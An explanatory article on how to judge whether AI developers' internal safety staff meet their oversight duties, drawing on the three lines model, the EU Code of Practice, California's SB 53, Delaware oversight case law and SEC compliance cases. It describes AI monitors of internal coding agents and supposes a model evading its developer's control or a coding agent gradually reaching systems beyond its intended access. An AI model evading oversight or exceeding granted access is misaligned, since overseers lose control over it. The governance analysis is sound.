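# How to judge whether an AI developer's internal safety staff have discharged their oversight duties

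## Which staff oversee safety at an AI developer, and what are they supposed to do?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ internal safety staff whose job includes testing models for dangerous abilities before release, monitoring how people use them afterwards, checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, and objecting when they think a decision is unsafe. These staff have an oversight duty, which is an obligation to watch over a defined area of risk, look into warning signs and report them to someone able to act. They discharge that duty by doing what it requires, whether or not harm follows.

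A company's safety framework is usually the main written source on who does what. This published policy covers which risks the company tests for, which results require safeguards, and who decides. Job titles differ between developers, but the functions are similar.

### The people and bodies involved

Evaluation teams test models on tasks relevant to harms such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons, and compare the results with thresholds in the framework. OpenAI gives much of this work to a head of preparedness. When OpenAI was recruiting for the post in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the holder would develop threat models (accounts of how a harm could occur), run capability evaluations, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needs more safeguards or a restricted release.

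Monitoring teams watch models in use, including use by the developer's own engineers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs from company publications how this works for internal coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with light supervision. One AI model reads the agents' sessions and flags suspicious ones, a second stage filters and summarises the flags, and a small human team reads a minority of what remains. OpenAI reported that it covered about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with review about 30 minutes after the event, and had roughly 1,000 moderate-severity escalations (concerns taken to a higher authority inside the company) in five months. Anthropic's reviewers read about thirty summaries a week. Incident-response staff investigate whatever the reviewers pass to them.

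Before a release, a committee or a senior officer advises on whether the evidence is good enough. According to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit, its Safety Advisory Group evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies and makes recommendations to leadership. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer in this role. A board committee sits above the executives. OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and gave it authority to delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

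Compliance and internal audit are much older professions than any of these. Compliance staff, often lawyers, work out what the law requires and help the company meet it. Internal auditors assess the company's risk management from inside and report to the board, not to management. Internal audit dates from the 1930s as a discipline and is standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes AI developers that pay outsiders to test particular model capabilities and obtain security certificates, but finds little evidence that anyone gives assurance on their governance or on their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

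### One release decision and the three lines model

Many industries, including finance and aviation, use the three lines model to sort such functions. The first line is the managers who run a risky activity and manage its risks. The second line supports, monitors, and challenges those managers. The third line is the internal auditors, who check the other two. The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. The usual version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body that called the model the "three lines of defense" until it published a revision (IIA, 2020).

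Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how an AI company could fill each line. The scheme is easiest to follow through a single release, here with the bodies named in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. (OpenAI is preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the details may change.)

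When a research group has trained a new model and a product group wants to sell it, both groups are in the first line. They own the risk, so they have to work out how people could misuse the model, train it to refuse dangerous requests, protect it from theft and tell the board how much risk remains. Responsibility runs from the project lead up to the executive in charge of research or product. Schuett advised against splitting it between two executives, because that can dilute it.

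When evaluations show that a model has reached the capability threshold OpenAI labels High, the framework says OpenAI may not deploy it until the associated risks are sufficiently small. At the next threshold, Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The research group proposes safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group recommends what level and type the release needs. The advisers are doing second-line work, which means they contribute expertise and look for faults in the proposal. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects their recommendation, and the board committee oversees leadership.

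If the company has an internal auditor reviewing the release, the auditor checks whether the evaluators tested the version of the model that the company shipped, whether the advisers saw every result, including unfavorable ones, and whether engineers switched on the safeguards that leadership had made a condition of release. The auditor can interview research leads, attend meetings or commission a red team to attack the model and find its weaknesses. The auditor reports the findings to the board's audit committee, whose part-time members otherwise depend on what the executives tell them.

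The scheme is hard to apply to technical safety researchers, the staff an outsider would probably think of first. A researcher might develop the training method that makes a model refuse to help with a pathogen. This is first-line work because building a safeguard is managing a risk, and Schuett's sample organisation chart puts the head of alignment and the research teams in the first line. If the same researcher then designs the test of whether the refusals hold up, and drafts the passage declaring them adequate in the risk report (the developer's written assessment of its models' risks and its safeguards), they are doing the second line's job on their own work. Even when acting in good faith, someone who has spent months closing the loopholes they could think of will tend to test for those same loopholes.

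Which line a team belongs to depends largely on whether it has the power to decide. Schuett places a legal team in the first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance, and in the second if it only writes opinions. By the same test, OpenAI's head of preparedness may belong partly to both, since the post combines running evaluations with deciding which restrictions follow from them.

Schuett recommended giving second-line duties to risk management and legal teams and, arguably, not to technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. In 2023, however, medium-sized AI labs usually had no risk management team. OpenAI's Preparedness team, then new, was the exception. The advice also risks excluding the people who build safeguards, who are often the best at recognizing a weak evaluation. A standing complaint about this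 model of oversight in banking is that the second line lacks the skill to challenge the first. If a company lets one person both build safeguards and oversee them, an assessor has to judge the two jobs separately, because an excellent safeguard is no evidence that anybody checked it.

The effectiveness of the three lines model is uncertain. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75 per cent said that their organisation followed it, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it helps organisations meet their risk objectives. Critics say that second-line staff are too close to the people pursuing profit, that they see only what the first line chooses to show them, and that several layers of checking can leave nobody feeling responsible. Scandals at companies that used the model are slight evidence against it, though those companies may have implemented it badly. An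 assessor can therefore learn from a chart of the three lines who was supposed to do what, but not much more.

### Where the duties come from

Safety staff usually get their duties from some mix of the company's own safety framework, delegation by the board, and the law. The framework is the most specific of these sources but also the least secure, because the company can rewrite it.

The board delegates responsibility and resources to management, which delegates parts of both to teams. Everyone given responsibility for a risk must answer for it, and so must those above them. Under the IIA's three lines model, the governing body is "ultimately accountable for governance", no matter how much of the work others do.

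The most relevant laws place their duties on the company. If an evaluator skips a test that the company assigned in order to comply, the company has generally broken the law, but the evaluator has not. Because the laws set out only what the company must do, an internal document has to assign that work to particular staff. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the two regimes that bear most directly on internal safety staff, one European and one Californian.

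### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", in practice the makers of the most advanced models on the European market. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may demonstrate compliance by other means. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Commitment 8 of the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides responsibility inside the company into four kinds and describes who would normally hold each. The last column of the table below adds the nearest counterpart in the three lines model.

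| Responsibility | What the holder does | Where it would normally sit | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body | Governing body |
| Ownership | Manages the risks, and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, and the managers under them | First line |
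| Support and monitoring | Supports and monitors the risk processes, and conducts risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run the business that produces the risk | Second line |
| Assurance | Gives the board assurance about whether the processes are adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit team and outside help as appropriate | Third line |

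A signatory that adopts all of these arrangements, as far as is appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have defined responsibilities properly. That presumption does not extend to how well staff carry them out, so a company could still satisfy this measure if its well-placed risk officer did very little. The requirements are looser for smaller companies, which may, for example, give the oversight role to one board member.

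The Code and Schuett's scheme differ on who assesses risk. In Schuett's scheme, the first line estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, with help from the second. The Code normally assigns risk assessments to the monitoring executive. A research group that carried out the only risk assessment of its own model would therefore fit Schuett's scheme but not the Code's normal arrangement.

Commitment 8 also requires the company's governing bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with an assigned responsibility, in proportion to the risk. The Code names four types of resource: people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The last two are easy to overlook. A large, well-paid evaluation team may still fail to test a model properly because it cannot get enough computing time or see the training records. If so, the managers who control those things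 are at least partly responsible for the failure.

The remaining part of the commitment concerns risk culture, for which the Code gives seven example indicators:

- leaders set the tone, for instance by communicating the safety framework clearly to staff;
- staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- incentives, and enough independence for those who assess risk, discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment;
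- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework;
- people use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report;
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and keeps the policy easy to find;
- nobody retaliates against a person who gives the authorities information about systemic risk that the person reasonably believes to be true.

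These examples are joined by "and/or", so a company need not show all of them. Some are also easier to fake than others. Any chief executive can send an email about the framework, whereas survey results and a log of internal reports provide evidence that can be inspected. However, few or no reports could mean either that staff have nothing to report or that they are afraid to speak up.

Each signatory must describe in its framework how it has allocated these responsibilities, and must notify the EU's AI Office of the framework. The public may get less information, because the Code calls for publishing only a summarised version, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

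### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is binding, unlike the voluntary European code, but it is much less detailed about who does what. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework on catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single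 incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, several of which directly concern internal safety staff. One is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". Another is reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A third is the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Internal use matters because engineers may work with a model for months before any customer sees it.

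The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it has told the Office about. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Act also protects employees who report certain dangers.

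Under these governance provisions, a developer can choose whether to have a risk officer, an internal audit team or a separation between the staff who build and the staff who check. But a developer that writes an allocation of responsibility into its Californian framework must by law follow that allocation, because it has a duty to comply with its own framework.

### Duties that nobody publicly owns

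In June 2026, the Help Net Security news article *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* described several powers and duties that published safety frameworks include but do not assign to any person or team. The article is based on a workshop paper by Carlucci and colleagues, who work at Oxford, at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, or independently.

For this part of the work they used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, a safety engineering method for examining a system that exists only as a description. They combined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with risk reports, technical documentation and enacted law into an account of one generic developer. For each control, they recorded who acts, on what, and with what feedback about its current state. Where the sources lacked this information, they wrote "absent" rather than guessing. The resulting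 table has 21 rows and is fairly full for access controls, monitoring and code review, but much emptier for governance.

Four duties in Carlucci and colleagues' table have no person or team listed as in charge. The press account covers three of them: keeping the policy on which sensitive systems a model may reach up to date; assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing the regular summaries; and pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it drops. The fourth is reporting safety incidents to the regulator. Two of the four are legal duties. Carlucci and colleagues' discussion singles out only the risk assessment and its summaries as legally required, but their table shows that SB 53 also requires incident reporting.

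They also found that an executive-level safety officer can authorise temporary internal deployment of a model before a full audit is complete, but that no one in a matching role can reverse it. The second finding is too broad because, according to the same table, the officer can restrict the scope of deployment when making larger decisions about scaling, and OpenAI's board committee can delay a release. However, no one is publicly named as having the power to withdraw a model already in use inside the company.

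The paper acknowledges limits to its findings. The companies may have assigned owners they have not disclosed, the developer in the study is a composite, and other analysts could plausibly produce a different table from the same documents. The public record has also changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in late May, has a section headed "Allocation of responsibility for risk management". The paper does not cite this framework, so some of the gaps at OpenAI may have closed.

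Outsiders cannot judge the safety staff without knowing who was responsible for what. For example, engineers might grant the company's coding agent a series of exceptions to the access policy over a year, each of them sensible. By the end of the year, the agent can reach systems that nobody would have opened to it in a single step. The code reviewers who approved each change did their job, which was to judge changes individually. If the company had made someone responsible for the policy as a whole, that person should have to explain the failure. Two teams may each have assumed that the other was watching, a kind of gap that Schuett describes, in which case the fault lies in how managers coordinated them. Or the company may never have given anyone the task, in which case no member of the safety staff neglected a duty and the failure belongs to the executives and directors who assign duties.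 An outsider who knows only that the agent had too much access cannot tell which of these happened, but one who has the job descriptions and the minutes could.

Knowing who was responsible is not enough to judge their oversight either. The study's table names a safety officer and lists two powers for the role, but marks feedback as "absent" for both. A reader can identify who authorised an early deployment but not what test results that person had seen, or whether they ignored a warning or never received one.

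## What standard of conduct discharges an oversight duty?

Some duties require a result, and others require only that a person act with proper care. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so a report on the sixteenth day is late however hard the staff worked. A doctor, by contrast, has done her duty if she treats a patient skilfully, even if the patient dies.

An oversight duty is normally a duty to act with care rather than to achieve a result, because overseers monitor other people's work and do not control whether harm follows. If they were judged by results, a careful evaluator would breach the duty by missing a dangerous ability that no known test would have revealed, while a lazy one would meet it by approving a model that turned out to be harmless.

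Most safety jobs include both specific required tasks and a duty to take care. If the safety framework requires the evaluation team to run a particular test before release, an assessor can use a checklist to confirm whether the team ran it. But an assessor needs a standard of conduct to judge whether someone looked hard enough at an odd result, and AI developers have no settled standard. The nearest equivalents are in the Delaware courts' rulings on company directors and officers and the US securities regulator's treatment of compliance officers.

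### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" against their employees. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery narrowed that ruling in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, the case the modern oversight duty is named after.

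Caremark, a health care company with about 7,000 employees, had consulting and research contracts with doctors, some of whom sent it patients. Federal law forbids paying for referrals of patients on public insurance. Prosecutors indicted the company in August 1994, and within a day a shareholder suit on the company's behalf accused the directors of failing to supervise. The company later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Chancellor William Allen had only to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system adequate to bring problems to their attention. Where directors did not know about the wrongdoing, he thought only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable.

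The claims were extremely weak by that test. Caremark had a guide to lawful contracts that lawyers usually reviewed every year, an internal audit plan, and an outside auditor's report that found no material weaknesses in its controls. Allen refused to treat the size of the loss as evidence against the directors. He argued that judges and juries are poorly equipped to second-guess business decisions, and that directors who feared being second-guessed would take fewer risks than investors want. He quoted an earlier judge, Learned Hand, on a director called Andrews, who "was not very suited by experience" for the job. Hand would not hold Andrews liable for that, because the company had chosen him and he owed it only the ability he had.

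The Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) adopted this approach and divided it into two branches. Directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". They also breach it if they have such a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so miss problems that need their attention. Under this second branch, plaintiffs typically claim that the directors did nothing about red flags the system produced. Red flags are warning signs that would lead a competent person in the role to investigate or report.

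Both branches require bad faith. The directors must have known that they were not doing their duty, and even gross carelessness is not enough. The distinction matters because a Delaware company's charter can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith.

*Stone* shows how lenient the requirement is. AmSouth, a bank, paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious activity connected with a Ponzi scheme. The federal agency that polices money laundering found that the bank's programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight", and the Court of Chancery thought that, in hindsight, the internal controls had unquestionably been inadequate. The directors still won, and the Delaware Supreme Court said the shareholders were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith". The bank had an officer in charge of anti-money-laundering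 work, a compliance department of nineteen professionals, a board committee that oversaw the programme every quarter, and yearly presentations to the full board.

The Delaware Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. VanHofwegen's summary of the case for law students, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, reports that managers had received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak and that, allegedly, none reached the board. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the complaint also alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for the subject at its meetings, and no rule that managers must pass on safety reports.

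Blue Bell defended itself partly by pointing to its compliance with food regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports that the court held that nominal compliance did not imply that the board had a system for monitoring food safety. According to JD Supra, the court also found it insufficient that managers could raise food safety with the board when they saw fit. The court called food safety "essential and mission critical" to the business, a phrase the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell highlights. It allowed the suit to proceed on these allegations without deciding whether they were true.

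An AI developer's board could be in much the same position. The risk from dangerous capabilities is arguably as central to its business as the risk of listeria is to an ice cream maker's. If directors hear about evaluation results only when the executive launching the model chooses to mention them, they lack the kind of system *Marchand* requires, even if the evaluators work hard.

### When the duty reaches safety staff

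These rulings concerned directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty to officers, the senior people who run a company day to day. Shareholders had sued the company's global chief people officer, alleging that he let a culture of sexual harassment develop and harassed employees himself. His department allegedly ignored complaints, and workers in 30 cities walked out. The court refused to dismiss the claim, holding that corporate officers "owe a fiduciary duty of oversight as to matters within their ..." (quoted in Duane Morris, 2023).

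Officers must make a good-faith effort to set up information systems for their area of responsibility, notice red flags, and either deal with them or report them upward. Red flags include anything a senior officer or the board would want to know. An officer's duty is generally limited to their own area, but an officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it as another department's problem. Officers are liable for failing in these duties only if they acted in bad faith.

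The ruling's authority is uncertain. Five weeks later the court dismissed the whole suit, including the claim against the officer, because the shareholders had not shown they could bypass the board, which normally decides whether a company sues. Simpson Thacher (2023) wrote that the dismissal could raise questions about the January opinion's weight as precedent. Lawyers also disagree about how new the ruling was. Steptoe thought it put into writing what most people had understood for over 25 years, while Bainbridge (2023), in *Delaware Court’s McDonald’s Opinion*, saw it as another step in Caremark's "ingestion of all corporate law".

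Most safety staff are not officers. Mintz's *Delaware Court of Chancery Extends the Fiduciary Duty of Oversight* (2023) says it is unclear whether the ruling covers every officer or only senior ones, but infers that it covers all. Delaware law largely lets each company decide which posts are offices, through its bylaws or a board resolution. A chief risk officer or chief compliance officer appointed by the board is therefore likely to be an officer. Despite the title, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an officer in this sense only if the company has made the post an office, and the same is true of OpenAI's head of preparedness.

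Evaluators, red-teamers, alignment researchers and the people who review flagged sessions are ordinarily employees rather than officers, and so are most internal auditors. Their duties come from their contracts and job descriptions, and an employer can discipline them for carelessness that falls far short of bad faith. The *McDonald's* account of what an officer should do is still a fair description of their work, but failing to do it would not expose them to a suit for breach of an officer's oversight duty.

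### Compliance officers and "wholesale failure"

Compliance officers in finance resemble AI safety staff more closely than directors do, because their daily job is to check colleagues who are trying to make money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can charge them personally. Peirce (2020), in *When the Nail Fails*, a speech she gave as an SEC commissioner, took the usual account of when it does so from a 2015 speech by the SEC's enforcement director. He described three categories of case:

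- the officer took part in misconduct unrelated to compliance duties, such as hiding a theft of client money;
- the officer obstructed or misled the SEC's staff, for instance by giving them backdated records;
- the officer showed "a wholesale failure to carry out his or her responsibility".

Only "wholesale failure" is a standard of oversight, and it describes when officials choose to bring a case. The legal tests for liability can be lower. To prove that an officer aided and abetted a firm's violation, the SEC must show recklessness, meaning a danger so obvious that the officer must have been aware of it. To prove that an officer caused the violation, the SEC may need to show only negligence if the firm's own violation requires no intent, so a compliance officer who put in place a slightly weak policy could in theory be liable.

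Peirce argued that the SEC should not make full use of its power to charge compliance officers, because charging them for mere negligence deters people from compliance jobs and encourages those who stay to cover up failings. The SEC has declined to charge officers who were ill-equipped for their jobs, had too few resources or had too many other duties.

The SEC had no formal guidance on when to charge compliance officers, so the New York City Bar Association's compliance committee, working with three financial industry groups, proposed some. Their *Framework for Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* starts with the question of whether a charge would serve the SEC's regulatory goals, then gives six factors that should be present before the SEC alleges a wholesale failure. It also lists mitigating factors, including the officer's cooperation, good-faith work on policies,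 and obstacles the firm created. The proposal comes from the people it would protect, and it openly calls for a slightly higher standard for charging compliance officers than for charging businesspeople.

### The Kirkpatrick case

Jeffrey Kirkpatrick was the chief compliance officer and a principal of Hamilton Investment Counsel, an investment adviser in Georgia that managed about $196 million. The SEC accused Eric Hollifield, who co-owned the firm, of misappropriating over $1.7 million from investors. Separately, it charged Kirkpatrick with responding inadequately to red flags about Hollifield's outside business activities.

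The SEC's *In the Matter of Hamilton Investment Counsel, LLC and Jeffrey Kirkpatrick* (2022) lists the warnings Kirkpatrick received about a representative's outside business. He began receiving messages about it in February 2020. He told the representative to fill out the firm's disclosure form but never made sure that he completed it. In June he learned that the representative had not met the firm's requirements. In August he heard that the broker-dealer (the separate firm that handled Hamilton's trades) had flagged transfers of client assets to the business. In September he learned that the representative had taken steps to avoid the broker-dealer's compliance checks. He received more information in November and in January 2021, but reported the business to the broker-dealer only after June 2021.

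In *SEC Commissioner Peirce Discusses Chief Compliance Officer Liability*, Peirce supported the charge and used it to test the Bar's framework, which the SEC had not adopted. The table combines her answers with details from the order.

| The Bar's question | Kirkpatrick's case |
|---|---|
| Did the officer fail to make a good-faith effort? | From at least December 2019 he knew or should have known that the compliance programme was inadequate, and as a principal he had the authority to fix it |
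| Did the failure concern a central part of compliance? | Yes: outside businesses can create conflicts of interest and harm investors |
| Did it persist, or did the officer have several chances to correct it? | It lasted more than a year, through repeated warnings |
| Did it concern a discrete, specified obligation? | Peirce pointed to a more fundamental failure to use the programme to protect clients; the firm's manual also required a disclosure form and a review for conflicts |
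| Had the SEC issued rules or guidance on the subject? | Peirce considered the legal principles well established |
| Was there an aggravating factor? | The broker-dealer had flagged transfers of client assets |

Peirce relied on Kirkpatrick's role as a principal when addressing the general question of regulatory goals. Compliance officers usually answer for conduct that other people control, but Kirkpatrick could have changed the programme himself.

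Peirce's answer about a discrete obligation does not quite fit the question. The Bar wanted to protect officers who had breached no specific requirement, and she replied that the case was about something broader than a technical breach. A better answer is that the firm's manual required Kirkpatrick to obtain the form and check for conflicts.

Kirkpatrick settled without admitting or denying the findings. He paid $15,000 and was barred from supervisory and compliance roles, though he could apply to return after five years. The firm paid $150,000. Financial Advisor later reported that he had also accepted a suspension and a fine from the brokerage industry's own regulator over an allegation that he helped falsify a wire transfer form for Hollifield, again without admitting or denying it. If that allegation is true, he took part in misconduct as well as being an inattentive overseer.

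The case is useful to an assessor mainly for its dated list of warnings and responses. It also shows that a few half-measures, such as an unenforced instruction, do not amount to a response. It is much less useful as a guide to good work, because the order repeatedly states that Kirkpatrick did not take "sufficient steps" but hardly explains what would have been sufficient. Peirce wished the order had given more detail.

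### How well these standards suit AI safety

An assessor can readily apply the same basic structure to AI safety staff by asking whether a system existed for bringing dangerous results to someone able to act, and what the staff did when the system produced a warning. The level of fault required for a breach is harder to carry over, because courts and regulators chose it for reasons that only partly apply to AI safety staff.

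Chancellor Allen's case for leniency depends heavily on the interests of shareholders. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they may prefer bold directors to cautious ones, and they can elect someone else if they dislike a director's judgement. Many of the people a dangerous model might harm own no shares in the developer. They cannot reduce their risk of being killed by diversifying, and they did not choose the developer's directors or staff.

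Learned Hand excused Andrews partly because "Directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors". A head of evaluations is a specialist, hired for expertise the directors lack. Hand's reasoning therefore suggests that safety staff should be held to a higher standard than the board.

The Bar's factors raise different difficulties. One factor is whether the failure persisted or the officer had several chances to correct it. This suits a compliance programme that deteriorates over a year, but an AI developer can make an irreversible mistake in an afternoon, for example by publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Delaware law is a little more flexible here, since *McDonald's* allows for a "striking" failure to act as well as a sustained or systematic one. Another factor is whether the regulator had issued rules or guidance on the subject. Detailed rules on AI safety are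 few and new, so this factor would excuse a great deal.

Delaware's duty also grew out of cases about lawbreaking and the losses it caused the company. A model could contribute to a catastrophe without its developer having broken any law. SB 53 narrows this gap because a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own safety framework. An officer who knowingly let that happen would look more like the defendants in the Delaware cases.

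Peirce's worry about recruitment applies fully here. Few researchers would agree to run dangerous-capability tests if one wrong call could end their careers, and those who did might write less down. This is a good reason to punish only serious fault. But it doesn't affect how high a standard an assessor should use to judge the work, because finding that someone did the job badly need not carry a penalty.

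### Culpable, competent and sufficient

An outsider who asks whether safety staff did their job may want any of three judgements, but the law described so far covers only culpability.

Staff are **culpable**, meaning they deserve blame, if they knowingly neglected the duty or were reckless about it. The evidence is what they knew, when they knew it and what they did next. Clearing someone of culpability shows only that the person does not deserve punishment.

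Staff are **competent** if they did what a capable person in the role would have done with the same information, time and authority. Andrews, the unsuited director, was incompetent but not culpable.

Oversight is **sufficient** if the whole arrangement, including the tests, the people, the time allowed and the power to stop a release, is enough to keep the risk acceptably low. AmSouth's controls were insufficient, although the bank's directors were not culpable. Because sufficiency depends on the whole system, oversight can be insufficient even when every individual has performed well. It can also be sufficient when one person has performed badly but a colleague has caught the mistake.

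Competence is the best standard for judging whether safety staff have discharged their oversight duty. Avoiding bad faith is too little to expect of a specialist, and whether oversight is sufficient depends on budgets, schedules and decisions that safety staff often do not control. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release should still care most about sufficiency, because even blameless and capable staff offer no protection if the arrangement around them does not work.

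Competence is the hardest of these to judge because judging it requires a professional standard. Doctors and accountants have bodies that set one. Peirce pointed out that compliance officers do not, and suggested that they develop standards among themselves. AI safety staff are in a similar position. For now, an assessor has to assemble a standard from the developer's own framework and test procedures, published research methods and the practice of other developers. With such a standard, the assessor can identify a team that falls below its peers but not a weakness that they all share.

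### An ambiguous result two days before launch

Suppose an AI developer plans to launch a model on Thursday. Its framework requires extra safeguards if the model correctly answers at least 60 per cent of 50 questions about making a biological weapon. On Tuesday the head of evaluations receives the results. Two graders agree that 28 answers are right and 16 are wrong, but they disagree about the other six. The score is therefore between 56 and 68 per cent, so the model may or may not have crossed the threshold. A longer test would take five days.

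In one version of the story, she sees that the six answers could change the result but does not want to delay the launch, so she reports 56 per cent without mentioning the disagreement. She is culpable because she understood why the disagreement mattered and withheld it from the board, which would plainly want to know. If she is an officer, a shareholder could try to argue that she breached the duty of oversight, but would also have to overcome the board's control over whether the company sues. If she is an ordinary employee, she is more likely to be dismissed than sued. Under the Bar's question about persistence, the failure's short duration, two days, would count in her favour, which is a good reason not to apply that factor mechanically to AI.

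In another version, she reads the six answers herself on Tuesday night, honestly concludes that all of them are wrong, and reports 56 per cent as a pass. She has not acted in bad faith, because she made an effort, however hurried, and believes what she wrote. But she has not done the job competently. She settled a dispute between two graders alone, under pressure from the launch date, and did not tell the people deciding on the release about the dispute.

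A competent head of evaluations would give the six answers to another expert who did not know what score the model needed. If this expert found one right, three wrong and two impossible to judge, the score would lie between 58 and 62 per cent, still on both sides of the 60 per cent line. She would also notice that the test is too short for the decision. If the 50 questions are a random sample of those she could have asked, a score of 56 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test would not have shown that the model was safely below 60 even if the graders had agreed on every answer. She would tell the safety committee in writing that the test cannot rule out that the model has crossed the line, and recommend that the committee either wait for the longer test or add the safeguards now.

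This discharges her duty for that week. Whether the oversight was sufficient depends on what happens next. If the committee waits, and a 400-question test gives a score of 50 per cent with a margin of about 5 points, the developer has a sound basis for saying that the model is below its threshold. The oversight is then sufficient for the risk only if the threshold is set at the right level and the questions measure what a would-be attacker needs. If the committee launches the model on Thursday with no extra safeguards, the oversight was insufficient, although she did her part well. Whether an attack occurs in the following year would not change either verdict, although hindsight bias after an attack would make her warning look clearer than it was.

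Judging her competence may also require looking at her work before launch week. If the company runs a 50-question test two days before launch and compares the score with a sharp threshold, the test won't settle most close cases. She is not to blame for that plan if managers imposed it over her objections. But if she designed it herself in the spring, with enough time and computing power to do better, her careful work in launch week was partly making up for her own mistake.

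## Should outsiders presume that internal safety staff are doing their job?

Outsiders rarely get a day-by-day account of safety staff's work, like the one about the head of evaluations and her six disputed answers. They usually have a safety framework, a risk report and a few job titles, and they have to decide what to assume about the work behind them. One option is a presumption of adequacy, which means assuming that the staff are doing their job until evidence shows otherwise.

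Presuming that internal safety staff are doing their job, or that they are not, settles three questions at once: who must produce evidence, how much they need, and what follows if nobody produces any. Suppose a regulator asks a developer for its evaluation team's records and receives only an organisation chart. The regulator must then treat the team as adequate or inadequate, depending on which it presumed, because it has no evidence to overturn the presumption. It could instead presume neither and give the team's work no weight when judging whether the model is safe. This avoids both blaming the staff and relying on work the regulator has not seen.

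### What existing rules presume

Other fields have answered the three questions in very different ways.

| Rule | Who must produce evidence | How much | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business judgement presumption, Delaware | The shareholder who challenges the directors | Enough to show a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross carelessness | The directors win |
| UK senior bankers, as enacted in 2013 | The manager, once the bank has broken a rule in the manager's area | Enough to satisfy the regulator that the manager took reasonable steps | The manager is guilty of misconduct |
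| UK senior bankers, since 2016 | The regulator | Enough to show that the manager did not take reasonable steps | The regulator cannot find misconduct |
| Auditing standards ISA 610 and AS 2605 | The outside auditor, by examining the internal auditors | Enough to judge their competence and objectivity, plus tests of their work | The outside auditor cannot use the work |
| EU AI Act, harmonised standards | The provider | Enough to show that it conforms to the standard | The provider must show compliance in another way |

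Under the business judgement presumption, usually worded as in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), courts presume that directors who made a business decision were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that it served the company. The presumption covers decisions, including a deliberate decision to do nothing, but not neglect. Directors who never considered a matter are judged under the more specific law of oversight. Directors who stood to gain personally from a decision can lose the protection and may have to prove that the deal was fair.

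Both limits on the presumption would matter for safety staff. Outsiders often want to know whether anyone looked at a risk at all, and the presumption doesn't cover that. If the staff own shares that would rise in value after a release, they also have the kind of personal interest that weakens the presumption.
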